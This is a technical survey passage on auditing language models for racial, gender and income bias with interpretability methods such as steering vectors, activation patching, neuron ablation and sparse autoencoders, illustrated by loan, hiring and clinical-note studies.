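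A model that can read names and deny loans has the parts it needs to deny loans based on applicants' names. The claim that it could discriminate is therefore useful only when the auditor specifies what change would cause the discrimination and how likely that change is. An extra field on the application form is an ordinary change, but someone is unlikely to add forty copies of a vector to layer 24 unless they control the model and intend to alter its decisions.

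Fuentes and Mueller use "bias" more broadly, counting a model as biased if race, gender or income affects its internal estimate of a person's competence, even if its output stays the same. In a test with questions about work, these attributes changed the internal estimate. The complexity of the answers differed between high- and low-income users but hardly changed with race or gender.

But an internal score may not affect decisions in the way its name suggests. In Fuentes and Mueller's hiring task, the candidates Llama-3-8B rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. So an auditor who found lower scores for one group could not assume that the group was at a disadvantage.

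The size of an internal difference is also a poor guide to the size of the difference in outputs. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) changed the stated gender of users who wanted film recommendations and compared the shift in activations with the shift in recommendations. The association was 0.24 in Mistral-7B and only 0.06 in Llama-8B, where many users received quite different recommendations after a small internal change.

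### Whether to test both

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that auditors should test outputs and internals together. In their view, Gemma reaches equal decisions by suppressing racial information, and a later change could undo the suppression. They found that light fine-tuning or changes to the prompt could produce a racial gap in approvals. They propose that regulators could ask suppliers to show that adding group difference vectors at sensitive layers does not systematically change decisions.

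Tripathy and Buckmann's concern about later changes is sound, since no output audit covers every future prompt. The evidence that instruction training suppressed a racial gap is weaker, because the version of Gemma without that training approved every application and so showed no gap to suppress. They leave open how much of the pattern comes from this training. Their proposed requirement would also need to limit the multiplier applied to a difference vector. Almost any such vector has some small effect on the answer, so a model that treats applicants equally could fail if the multiplier were large enough.

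The best reply to their proposal is that wider output tests find actual disparities, without the problem of interpreting the effects of a large steering intervention. Llama-3.1-8B passed the mortgage test when only the name varied, and steering produced no reliable findings about it. But when Agarwal and colleagues varied the neighbourhood description instead, the same model denied 54.7% of New York applications placed in largely Hispanic areas and 34.0% of the same applications placed in largely White ones. Part of that gap may come from small differences in neighbourhood income, but an auditor with a limited budget would have learned more from the second output test than from steering.

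Internal measurements could still help an auditor choose those output tests. The auditor could run a lender's past applications through the model and record where each one lies along the difference vector. Applications that lie unusually far towards one group, perhaps because of an employer, a postcode or a phrase in a covering letter, are the most likely to trigger any effect the vector has. The auditor could then copy those applications, change only the suspected cue, and count how many decisions change without steering the model.

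## Tracing group effects to attention heads and neurons

Each vector in the mortgage experiment combined everything that separated the two sets of names at one layer, so it could not show which components detected the name or which used it to raise or lower the margin. An auditor might want to know this to repair a model, or to check whether components with opposite effects cancel out. Direct logit attribution calculates what each component adds to the answer. Activation patching tests what happens when a component behaves as it would for a different applicant.

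### Splitting a margin into parts

To get the logits, the model rescales the final residual stream at the last token and multiplies it by one vector for each word in the vocabulary. Let *u* be the vector for "approve" minus the vector for "deny", and let *s* be the number by which the model divides when it rescales. A component that added the vector *c* to the stream then contributed

(*c·u*)/*s*

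to the decision margin. Direct logit attribution calculates this number for every component, and the numbers add up to the margin.

For activation patching, the auditor runs the model on Emily's application and saves each component's output. They run it on Lakisha's and record the margin. Then they run Lakisha's application again, replace one component's output with the one saved from Emily's run, and let the later layers recompute everything that depends on it. The patching score is

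(margin after patching − Lakisha's margin) / (Emily's margin − Lakisha's margin)

A score of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it closed the whole gap. The two names must split into the same number of tokens so that positions in the two runs line up.

In this invented example, the application gets a margin of 2.0 as Emily and 1.0 as Lakisha.

| Component | Contribution as Emily | Contribution as Lakisha | Lakisha's margin after patching | Patching score |
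|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early head | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Middle neuron | +1.0 | +0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Late head | −0.4 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Everything else | +1.4 | +1.4 | – | – |

The early head reads the name and passes a signal to the middle neuron, which changes the margin. Attribution gives the early head a score of zero because the head adds nothing directly to the answer, but patching gives it the same score as the neuron. The patching scores add up to more than 1 because the early head and the neuron are on the same path, so patching either one closes the same part of the gap. The late head has a negative attribution because it pushes both applicants towards denial, but a positive patching score because it pushes Lakisha harder.

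The direction of the patch can matter too. Suppose the margin falls if either of two heads signals Lakisha's name. Copying one head's output from Emily's run into Lakisha's then changes nothing, because the other head still sends the signal. But copying one head's output from Lakisha's run into Emily's lowers Emily's margin by the full amount. An auditor who patched only from Emily's run into Lakisha's, one head at a time, would miss both heads.

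### Where the approach came from

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought this kind of test to the study of bias in language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They borrowed it from statistics, where causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a treatment has its effect. For example, a drug might help patients directly but also give them headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches has its own effect. The effect through the aspirin is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect.

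In a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt, and the mediator, like the aspirin, is a neuron or attention head. Vig and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The nurse said that", compared the probabilities of continuing with "he" and "she", and then changed "nurse" to "man". To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it would have had for "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

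The same calculation works for the middle neuron in the table. Changing Emily to Lakisha lowers the margin by 1.0 in total. Changing only the neuron lowers it by 0.8, and changing the name while holding the neuron fixed lowers it by 0.2. Here the two effects add up to the total, but they may not when components interact.

The survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023) reports that Vig and colleagues found gender effects concentrated in a small part of the network, where some components strengthened them and others weakened them. *What Changed?* (2022) used the method to study models that researchers had tried to debias. The neurons with the largest effects were mostly in the layer that looks up the word vectors and the layer after it. This is partly expected, since changing a neuron that represents the word "nurse" before any other processing is almost the same as changing the word.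 The most important attention heads were in different layers in different models.

### Recognising discrimination in a complaint

Golgoon and colleagues at Discover applied attribution and patching to fair-lending questions. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They number layers and heads from zero, and "head 10.7" means head 7 in layer 10.

The first prompts contained complaints. In one, a customer said the lender was refusing a payment plan "because I'm on unemployment", and the prompt asked whether this violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" averaged 0.81, so "Yes" was a little over twice as probable as "No". In the attribution results, heads 11.4, 8.9 and 6.3 contributed most towards "Yes", and heads 0.6, 11.0 and 10.7 contributed most towards "No". The MLP blocks in layers 2 and 4 also pushed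 strongly towards "Yes". These figures do not show whether the model recognises discrimination or tends to answer "Yes" to any such question.

For patching, the researchers wrote a different set of prompts that compared two loan applicants. In the "clean" version, a man with a credit score of 600 qualified for an $80,000 loan, while a woman with the same income and a score of 800 qualified for only $40,000. Asked whether this was a gender-based violation, the model favoured "Yes". In the "corrupted" version, both applicants were men, and the model favoured "No". The researchers then copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted one.

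Among the later heads, 10.2, 10.7 and 11.3 moved the answer most towards "Yes", while 9.6 and 10.6 moved it the other way. Patching the residual stream one token at a time showed that a few positions mattered most, including the woman's name and the words "She" and "gender". Information from the name began to reach the last token around layers 5 and 6.

Head 10.7 therefore counts against "Yes" in the attribution results and in favour of it in the patching results. The difference in prompts may fully explain this. But the two methods could also disagree on a single prompt, either as they do for the late head in the table or because head 10.7 affects the answer through layer 11.

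The patching results average over only four prompts. With 144 heads, some could score highly because of the particular names in those prompts, so the ranking needs to be checked on new prompts. The model may also have ignored the loan terms, since a woman and the word "gender" would be enough to distinguish the clean prompts from the corrupted ones. One way to test this would be to give the woman the lower credit score, so that something other than gender could explain her smaller loan.

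Some evidence also suggests that these heads are not specific to discrimination. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) patched the same model on general finance prompts, such as whether a company's share price is likely to rise when its revenue grows. Head 10.7 again helped the correct answer and head 9.6 again hurt it, although none of these prompts mentioned a group of people.

### From labelling complaints to treating customers

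Golgoon and colleagues studied how a model labels a lender's behaviour. A bank might use such a model to sort complaints. The attention heads that help the model recognise discrimination may not be the ones that would make it discriminate if it decided on loans itself.

To study treatment, the auditor would have to measure the model's own decision on matched applications, and that decision would have to differ between groups. In the mortgage experiment, Gemma's margins hardly differed between the two sets of names, so computing the patching score would often mean dividing by a number close to zero. Mistral Small 24B would be a better subject because it showed a racial gap in the hiring experiment with Meta's description.

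The auditor would need hundreds of files and many names, and would use half of them to choose the important heads. They would then ablate those heads on the other half and count how many decisions changed for each group. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads would show how much of the change came from general damage to the model.

### From race probes to neurons in clinical notes

Hu and colleagues, whose comparison of stated and implied race appears in the first section, looked for individual neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sentences from the same clinical notes.

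They trained a probe to predict race from the last layer's activations, which gave one direction for each group. For each group, they took the 20 neurons in the last four layers whose output vectors aligned most closely with that group's direction. To see which words a neuron promotes, they multiplied its output vector by the model's vocabulary vectors, as in direct logit attribution, and took the highest-scoring words. They kept only the neurons whose words clearly fitted the group. One Llama neuron promoted "Chinese", "China" and "Beijing", and one Qwen neuron promoted "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation".

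This search selects neurons by their output, so they may not respond to text about the group in question. The researchers also measured activations on a separate collection of statements about minority groups. The neurons found for Latino people were clearly more active on text about Latino people in two of the models, but those found for Asian and Native American people showed weak or inconsistent patterns.

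To test whether the neurons affect answers, the researchers asked each model to choose a patient's race from three options, given only sentences that implied race without stating it. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then made the activations of the neurons for the wrongly chosen group strongly negative, multiplying positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5, so that the neurons suppressed the words they usually promote. The table shows the results for neurons found from direct mentions of race.

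| Model | Most common mistake | Number of patients | Correct after sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | White patient labelled Asian | 27 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | White patient labelled Black | 16 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | White patient labelled Asian | 395 | about 80% |

The original wrong label disappeared in all three models. Flipping the neurons found from indirect mentions corrected fewer answers and left some of the original errors, even though the notes in this test contained only indirect cues. Hu and colleagues suggest that several parts of the network support those cues, so the others compensate when one set of neurons changes. Stronger flipping did not help. With a factor of 20, Qwen failed to name any of the groups in 63% of cases, and Mistral increasingly answered "Asian" instead of "White".

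The corrections are less impressive than they look, because the flipped neurons sit close to the output and promote words such as "Asian". Suppressing them may simply stop the model from answering "Asian", which leaves two options for a White patient it had mislabelled as Asian, one of them correct. The same change might make the model mislabel every Asian patient, so the test should include patients the model originally labelled correctly.

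Qwen's activations also suggest a general lean towards one answer. The neurons for "Asian" were more active on average for correctly labelled White patients (6.0) than for correctly labelled Asian patients (3.9). The prompt listed "Asian" as the last option, which may have helped activate these neurons.

A model can also guess a patient's race without treating patients differently. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or recommended treatment. An auditor could test this by flipping those neurons while the model recommends pain relief for matched patients, then comparing the doses.

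### Few layers, but shared connections

Hu and colleagues conclude that race is spread over many neurons. Other researchers describe bias as localised, but they use the word for quite different findings.

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, studied edges, the connections between components, in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. They used prompts such as "Afghan people are so" to test whether the next word was positive or negative for each of 224 nationalities. They used other prompts, which named a profession, to test whether the next word was male or female.

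To score an edge, the researchers estimated how the model's output would change if that edge carried the signal from a different prompt, such as one about Emirati people, for whom they had observed no bias. Swapping the signals one edge at a time would take too long, so they used edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in each signal by the output's sensitivity to that signal. This gives estimates for all the edges from two forward passes and one backward pass.

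The important edges clustered in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 Small. In Llama-2 they were mainly in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, which is 14 of its 32 layers and more than "a few" suggests. To reduce the bias measure by 90%, the researchers had to ablate about 40% of the edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2 and 60% in GPT-2 Large. Ablating that many edges could disrupt almost any ability. The bias measure was the total probability of positive or male words among the ten most likely words, so it would also fall if the model began to produce nonsense.

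They then corrupted a much smaller set of edges: the top 400 in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2. They tested two other abilities, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and finding the names in a text. The table gives some of the percentage changes.

| Model | Prompt used to find the edges | Bias | Grammar | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | "Afghan people are so" | −36 | −23 | −20 |
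| GPT-2 Large | "Afghan people are so" | +9 | −3 | −6 |
| Llama-2 | "Afghan people are so" | −9 | −2 | 0 |
| Llama-2 | "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −35 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2 | "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" | −29 | −6 | −6 |

Chandna and colleagues conclude that biased behaviour shares components with other language abilities. The evidence is strong in GPT-2 Small but uneven in Llama-2, where ablating one set of edges reduced bias by about a third while barely affecting those abilities.

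### Removing a handful of neurons

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about other abilities. They gave three small models pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "The Christian was applying for the job" and "The Muslim was applying for the job". They scored each neuron by averaging its activation over each prompt, taking the absolute difference between the two prompts in a pair, and averaging that difference over all pairs. They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

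The average score was highest in the final layer for all 30 combinations of model, language and attribute. This may partly reflect scale, as with the difference vector in the mortgage experiment, because the researchers did not adjust for any general growth in activations across layers.

The bias scores come from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. The text gives the answer to some questions but not to the ambiguous ones, where a model should say that it cannot tell. A positive score means the model leans towards the stereotype. These results are for religion in English.

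| Model | Neurons removed | Ambiguous | Answer in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.5% | −1.7% |

Removing more neurons did not steadily reduce bias. Martra and colleagues attribute this to their score, which ignores direction. Suppose one neuron makes a stereotyped answer more likely when the person is Muslim and another makes it less likely by the same amount. Both get the same score, but removing the first reduces bias and removing the second increases it. Text from the smaller model shows both effects. Before the researchers removed five neurons linked to race, the model wrote that a police officer threatened to shoot a Black man. After the removal, it wrote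 that the officer threatened to search him. But with the same neurons missing, the model also wrote that neighbours "started to hate" a Latino family, which it had not written before the removal.

A neuron can also respond to a group without affecting the answer much. Removing the highest-scoring neuron changed the overall bias scores by about 0.1 points. Robbani's attention head, which mapped survey differences well, also had little effect on the answer. Martra and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work on BERT, which selected neurons that pushed towards a particular stereotyped answer and found that removing them consistently made the model less confident in that answer.

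The smaller Llama kept an average of 99.49% of its performance on five general benchmarks in experiments that removed 5 or 20 of its 131,072 neurons. The researchers take this as evidence that demographic processing and general abilities use separable circuits, but a model would probably tolerate losing almost any 20 neurons. The researchers did not remove random neurons for comparison, so they did not test whether the benchmark results and the changes in bias depended on which neurons were removed.

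The circuits for different attributes also overlap more than the paper suggests. In the Llama models, the top-scoring sets for any two attributes shared 20 to 32% of their combined neurons. For sets of equal size, this means that 34 to 49% of one attribute's neurons also belong to the other's. Gender shared the fewest neurons with other attributes, which fits Chandna and colleagues' finding that the edges for gender and nationality barely overlapped.

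### A stricter meaning of "localised"

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, though they did not study bias. They looked for the neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses to match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs.

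A good circuit is both faithful and complete. It is faithful if the model still prefers the correct verb by nearly the usual margin when every neuron outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation. It is complete if fixing the neurons inside the circuit instead removes nearly all of that preference. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons met both criteria almost perfectly, with the attention heads still working as usual.

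Using the individual numbers in an MLP block's output as units, instead of its neurons, required about 100 times as many units. Two studies of the same model can therefore disagree about whether a behaviour is localised or distributed partly because they divided the model into different units.

The disagreement about other abilities has a similar explanation. Chandna and colleagues corrupted hundreds or thousands of edges chosen for their effect on the next word, and some of those probably help to complete any sentence. Martra and colleagues removed a few neurons chosen because they reacted to a group, and some of those may do little. Neither result shows how far unequal treatment and general ability depend on the same components. A fair comparison would require separately removing a set of edges and a set of neurons from one model, with each set reducing the same group gap by the same amount,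 and then measuring the effect on other abilities.

For a loan model, Arora and colleagues' checks would apply to the difference in margins between matched applications. A faithful circuit would reproduce that difference by itself, and averaging the circuit's activations would remove it. None of the bias studies described here has shown a circuit that passes both checks for a gap in lending, hiring or medical decisions.

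Even a circuit that passed might change when the model or prompt does. When Chandna and colleagues trained their models further on Shakespeare, the bias stayed the same but the important edges changed. Adding "As expected" to the nationality prompts also produced a largely different set of edges. In *What Changed?*, both debiasing and ordinary fine-tuning appeared to alter how attention heads behaved. If a lender disabled three heads to close a gap, it would have to measure the gap again after every update to the model or the application form, because other heads might then produce it.

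## Searching for group-related features with sparse autoencoders

An auditor has to choose a group before training a probe or building a difference vector. Examining individual neurons doesn't require this, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role in a decision hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. If each feature has a recognisable meaning, an auditor can read through the features that contributed to a decision and may notice an association that nobody thought to test.

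### From an activation to a list of features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder, and *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives their simplest form. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of feature strengths *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*Eh* + *a*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

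*ĥ* = *Df* + *c*

The matrix *D* holds one direction per feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector *c*. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the SAE learns to use only a few at a time.

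Suppose an activation is (1.3, 1.6) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation exactly with the first two directions, at strengths 1.3 and 1.6. With *λ* = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.29. It could also use only the third direction at strength 2, which gives (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is then 0.01 and the penalty 0.20, so using one feature with a small error gives a lower total (0.21) than using two features with no error (0.29).

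That error can matter in an audit because no feature describes that part of the activation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers, and the errors still made up 1 to 15% of the variation in the activations.

SAEs are trained without group labels, so an auditor of a lender's model could rank features by how much removing each one changes the decision margin, then look at what the top ones respond to. They might find that the model penalises applicants who mention night shifts, which a probe for race would not reveal. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are best used to discover unknown concepts like this one, and that simpler methods may work better when the auditor already knows which concept to remove or amplify.

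### How features get their labels

An SAE produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and describe what they have in common. Marks and colleagues did this by hand, and also checked which words became more or less likely when they removed the feature. Large SAEs have too many features to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions.

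Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found that feature labels based on general text could be misleading for hospital notes. A feature labelled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" often responded to heart valve replacements. Another, labelled as highway development, responded to words such as "bypass" and in these notes was about blood vessels and dialysis. Ahsan and Wallace had Llama-3.1-70B write new labels from ten clinical passages that activated each feature and ten that did not, then scored the labels by how well they distinguished other active passages from inactive ones.

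An accurate label describes what activates a feature, but it may not describe how the feature affects the output. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) selected features that separated stereotyped answers from other answers. Of the 139 labeled features, 123 matched the social category used to select them, such as age or disability. But removing a single feature could raise or lower measured bias, and no feature had consistent effects across all the categories.

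### Early attempts to remove or amplify features

Marks and colleagues tested feature removal on a classifier that labeled people as professors or nurses based on short biographies. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They then found the 67 features that contributed most to its outputs, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero.

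The table shows results on new biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The third column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
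| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The features worked much better than the neurons, even though the researchers chose the features without gender labels and the neurons came from a search that used them.

However, the test was easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that removing only ten features, all from the SAE next to the word vectors, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a new classifier, without an SAE, gave 93.7% and 89.2%. Later work such as *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses these biographies,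 but good results on them are weak evidence that an SAE could isolate race in a loan file, where the signal may be spread over a postcode, an employer and a college.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes tests on a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using an SAE with 34 million features. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias or politics and added each one's direction to the model's activations at various strengths. General knowledge scores hardly changed at strengths between −5 and 5 on their scale, but fell sharply outside that range.

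Within the safe range, the effects of adjusting a feature were hard to predict from its label. When the researchers raised a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score on the BBQ questions rose by 10%, and its age bias score rose by 13%, although discussions of age did not particularly activate the feature. A feature for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration.

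Two broader features did better. Turning "multiple perspectives and balance" up to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without lowering accuracy on BBQ. A "neutrality and impartiality" feature also reduced bias in all nine categories but may have slightly lowered accuracy. The researchers sampled only ten answers per question, so small changes could be noise. In a limited comparison on the political questions, changing the prompt was about as precise as steering.

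### A feature for Black identity in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace used SAEs to look for racial associations in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They took discharge summaries of adults who had reported their race as Black or White; only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. They ran each summary through the model and an SAE with about 16,000 features at a middle layer, and recorded the highest value each feature reached in the text. They then trained a probe to predict the patient's race from those values.

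In both models, the feature with the most weight responded to mentions of African American identity. By itself, it distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

These scores suggest that the feature picks up signs of race beyond the few explicit mentions, but only if those mentions aren't concentrated in Black patients' notes. If a feature responded only to statements that a patient was Black, its AUC would be 0.5 plus half the share of Black patients' notes with such a statement. If that share were 4.3%, the AUC would be 0.52. But if a tenth of all the notes belonged to Black patients and doctors stated race only for them, the share would be 43% and the AUC about 0.72.

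The passages that activated the feature are clearer evidence. They mentioned conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, but also cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. A feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a similar pattern. An auditor who had only trained a probe for race would have learned that the model encoded race, but not that it linked Black identity to incarceration.

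To test whether the feature affects answers, Ahsan and Wallace amplified it while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays. They prompted the models to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain why. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Amplifying features for White identity lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

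None of the explanations mentioned race. In one example, the steered model labelled the patient African American and then justified its "yes" by citing stress, anxiety and medication. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed what changed the answer, as with Claude's hiring decisions in an earlier section.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The feature also responds to incarceration and violence, so amplifying it may have led the model to treat the patient as someone with a violent past, in addition to any effect of race. The researchers also chose the steering strength by looking for a high rate of "yes" answers in fluent text on 100 other summaries, which favours large effects. The comparison with White identity was also inexact, because the only features they found for it at the middle layer responded to any use of "white", as in "white blood cell", so they had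 to use features from later layers.

### Removing the feature from invented and real cases

Ahsan and Wallace next tested whether removing the feature reduces bias. They first had the models invent 500 short case descriptions, or vignettes, of patients with each condition, including the patient's race, and counted how many described a Black patient. For comparison, they left the feature in place and told the models to avoid demographics that reflect only stereotypes.

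| Condition (model) | Black patients, feature removed | Black patients, with instruction | Black patients, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 73% | 84% | 99% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2B) | 52% | 71% | 85% |
| History of cocaine abuse (2B) | 46% | 64% | 88% |

Removing the feature worked better than the instruction every time. The ideal share is not obvious, since fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy are more common among Black women, but 99% is clearly too high.

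The results were much weaker when the models had to judge a particular patient. The researchers took real hospital summaries, wrote either "African-American" or "white" into each one, and asked whether the patient was at risk of the condition. They also used 100 pairs of written cases in which the patient should receive pain relief. The table shows how much larger the margin of "yes" over "no" was for the Black version than for the white version, before any intervention.

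| Question | Model | Black minus White margin |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 |
| Risk of high blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 |
| Risk of uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 |
| Offer pain relief | 2B | 0.17 |
| Offer pain relief | 9B | −0.20 |

All five differences were statistically significant. A difference of 0.15 raises the odds of "yes" by about 16%, and 0.51 raises them by about 67%. The smaller model was more likely to offer pain relief to Black patients, and the larger one was less likely to.

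The researchers then removed every feature whose clinical label concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The racial difference shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for blood pressure, and did not change in the other three tests. The margin moved by at most 2.9%. Removing race features at five layers had almost the same effect as removing them at one. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests, though for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made "yes" more likely for White patients.

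Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be concentrated in a few features in simple tasks but mixed with clinical concepts in realistic ones. The form of the answer may also matter. In a vignette, the model has to write the patient's race, so removing a feature that promotes the word "Black" directly changes what the researchers count. In the realistic tasks, race has to affect a judgement about something else, and could do so through features with no racial label. To check, the auditor could rank all 16,000 features, including those with medical labels, by how much they contribute to the difference between the two versions.

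### Reducing stereotypes while keeping recognition

A model sometimes needs to recognise groups, for example to translate names correctly or detect discrimination in a complaint. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether removing features could reduce stereotypes about jobs while preserving this ability.

They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or eight jobs and told it to assign a race or gender to each item. For names, they measured accuracy. For jobs, where no answer is correct, they measured how far the model's choices were from an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They selected the top 100 features at each layer, once by estimated effect on the answer and once by correlation with the group. The table shows results for features found with the lists of names.

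| Group | Features removed | Names correct | Change in job stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | None | 94.9% | – |
| Race | Largest effect on the answer | 92.9% | −34.2% |
| Race | Highest correlation with the group | 95.2% | +23.6% |
| Race | Only those on both lists | 95.1% | +96% |
| Gender | None | 87.3% | – |
| Gender | Largest effect on the answer | 88.0% | −6.1% |

In the best result for race, stereotyping fell by about a third and name accuracy fell by 2.1% in relative terms. This is evidence that recognising a group and stereotyping it depend on partly different features. But removing the features that best tracked race made stereotyping worse, so an auditor who chose features that way could have done harm.

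The method failed when the model assigned education levels to jobs. Shan and Mueller compared the model's answers with US labour statistics and found that removing the features with the largest effect increased the mismatch by 75.5%. The model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost every job. It had chosen a master's degree for counsellors 75% of the time, but after the removal it chose a bachelor's 86% of the time. Removing the features most correlated with education instead reduced the mismatch by 30.7%.

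The race edit also made the model's choices more even for engineers and sheriffs but less even for janitors and carpenters. Editing features selected by effect made the output less fluent, raising perplexity (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text) by 30% on average, although the best race edit raised it by only 3.4%. When the model had to give the label before the word instead of after it, removing race features lowered accuracy and increased stereotyping.

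The features in the successful edits did not look racial either. The most influential ones responded to dates and numbers, programming code, and technical or scientific language. Shan and Mueller propose that the model uses formal language as a sign of competence, which it associates with particular groups. But the prompts contained little formal prose, only a list and strict formatting instructions. Features for code and numbers could instead help the model produce a list in the required format, which would also explain why the edits failed when the order changed.

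A test on ordinary sentences gives some support to the gender edits. Shan and Mueller used 240 sentences in which a pronoun contradicts the stereotype for a job, and asked the model whom the pronoun referred to. Removing the features with the largest effect raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. But removing features chosen in the three other ways raised it to between 78.3% and 78.9%, so the choice of features made little difference. Removing random features would show whether the improvement had anything to do with gender.

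### No race feature in the mortgage model

Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for race features in Gemma-3-12B, the model whose mortgage decisions they overturned by steering. They used SAEs with about 16,000 features at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. For each feature, they estimated how much its activation differed between Black-associated and White-associated names, after accounting for credit score, income, loan size, loan-to-value ratio and county. None of the features with the largest differences had a meaning related to race.

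They offer two explanations: the information may be distributed over many features, or the SAEs may be too small to have a feature for it. The first would reconcile the search with the steering results. Suppose the difference between the two sets of names were spread equally over 200 features with directions at right angles to each other. Each component would be only about 7% as long as the whole vector, so none would stand out in a ranking, but the steering vector would still contain all 200. An auditor could test this by rebuilding the difference vector from its largest features, adding more until steering with the rebuilt vector flips as many decisions as steering with the original.

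Size alone is a less convincing explanation, since Ahsan and Wallace found a feature for Black identity in an earlier Gemma model with SAEs of the same width. But their notes sometimes stated race, while the mortgage applications only implied it through a name. The model's activations for the two versions of an application also differed by only about 1% of the activation's length on average. An SAE that failed to reconstruct this difference would add only about 0.01% of the activation's squared length to its error, so training on such inputs would put almost no pressure on the SAE to learn a feature for it.

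A more specialised SAE might help. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that SAEs trained for a particular subject recovered features that a general SAE had left in its error term. A search that finds nothing with one SAE might also succeed with another for the same model. Tumurchuluun and colleagues compared two sets of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, one with about 50 features active at a time and the other with about 10,800. The features differed in how closely they matched particular words and in the effects of removing them.

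The choice of layers probably matters less here, because the search included layer 24, where steering worked. It could matter more in other audits. In the three models that Tumurchuluun and colleagues tested, probes detected stereotype-related information best in the middle layers, but the information's estimated influence on the answer was greatest at the last layer. The two peaks were separated by 36 to 53% of the model's depth.

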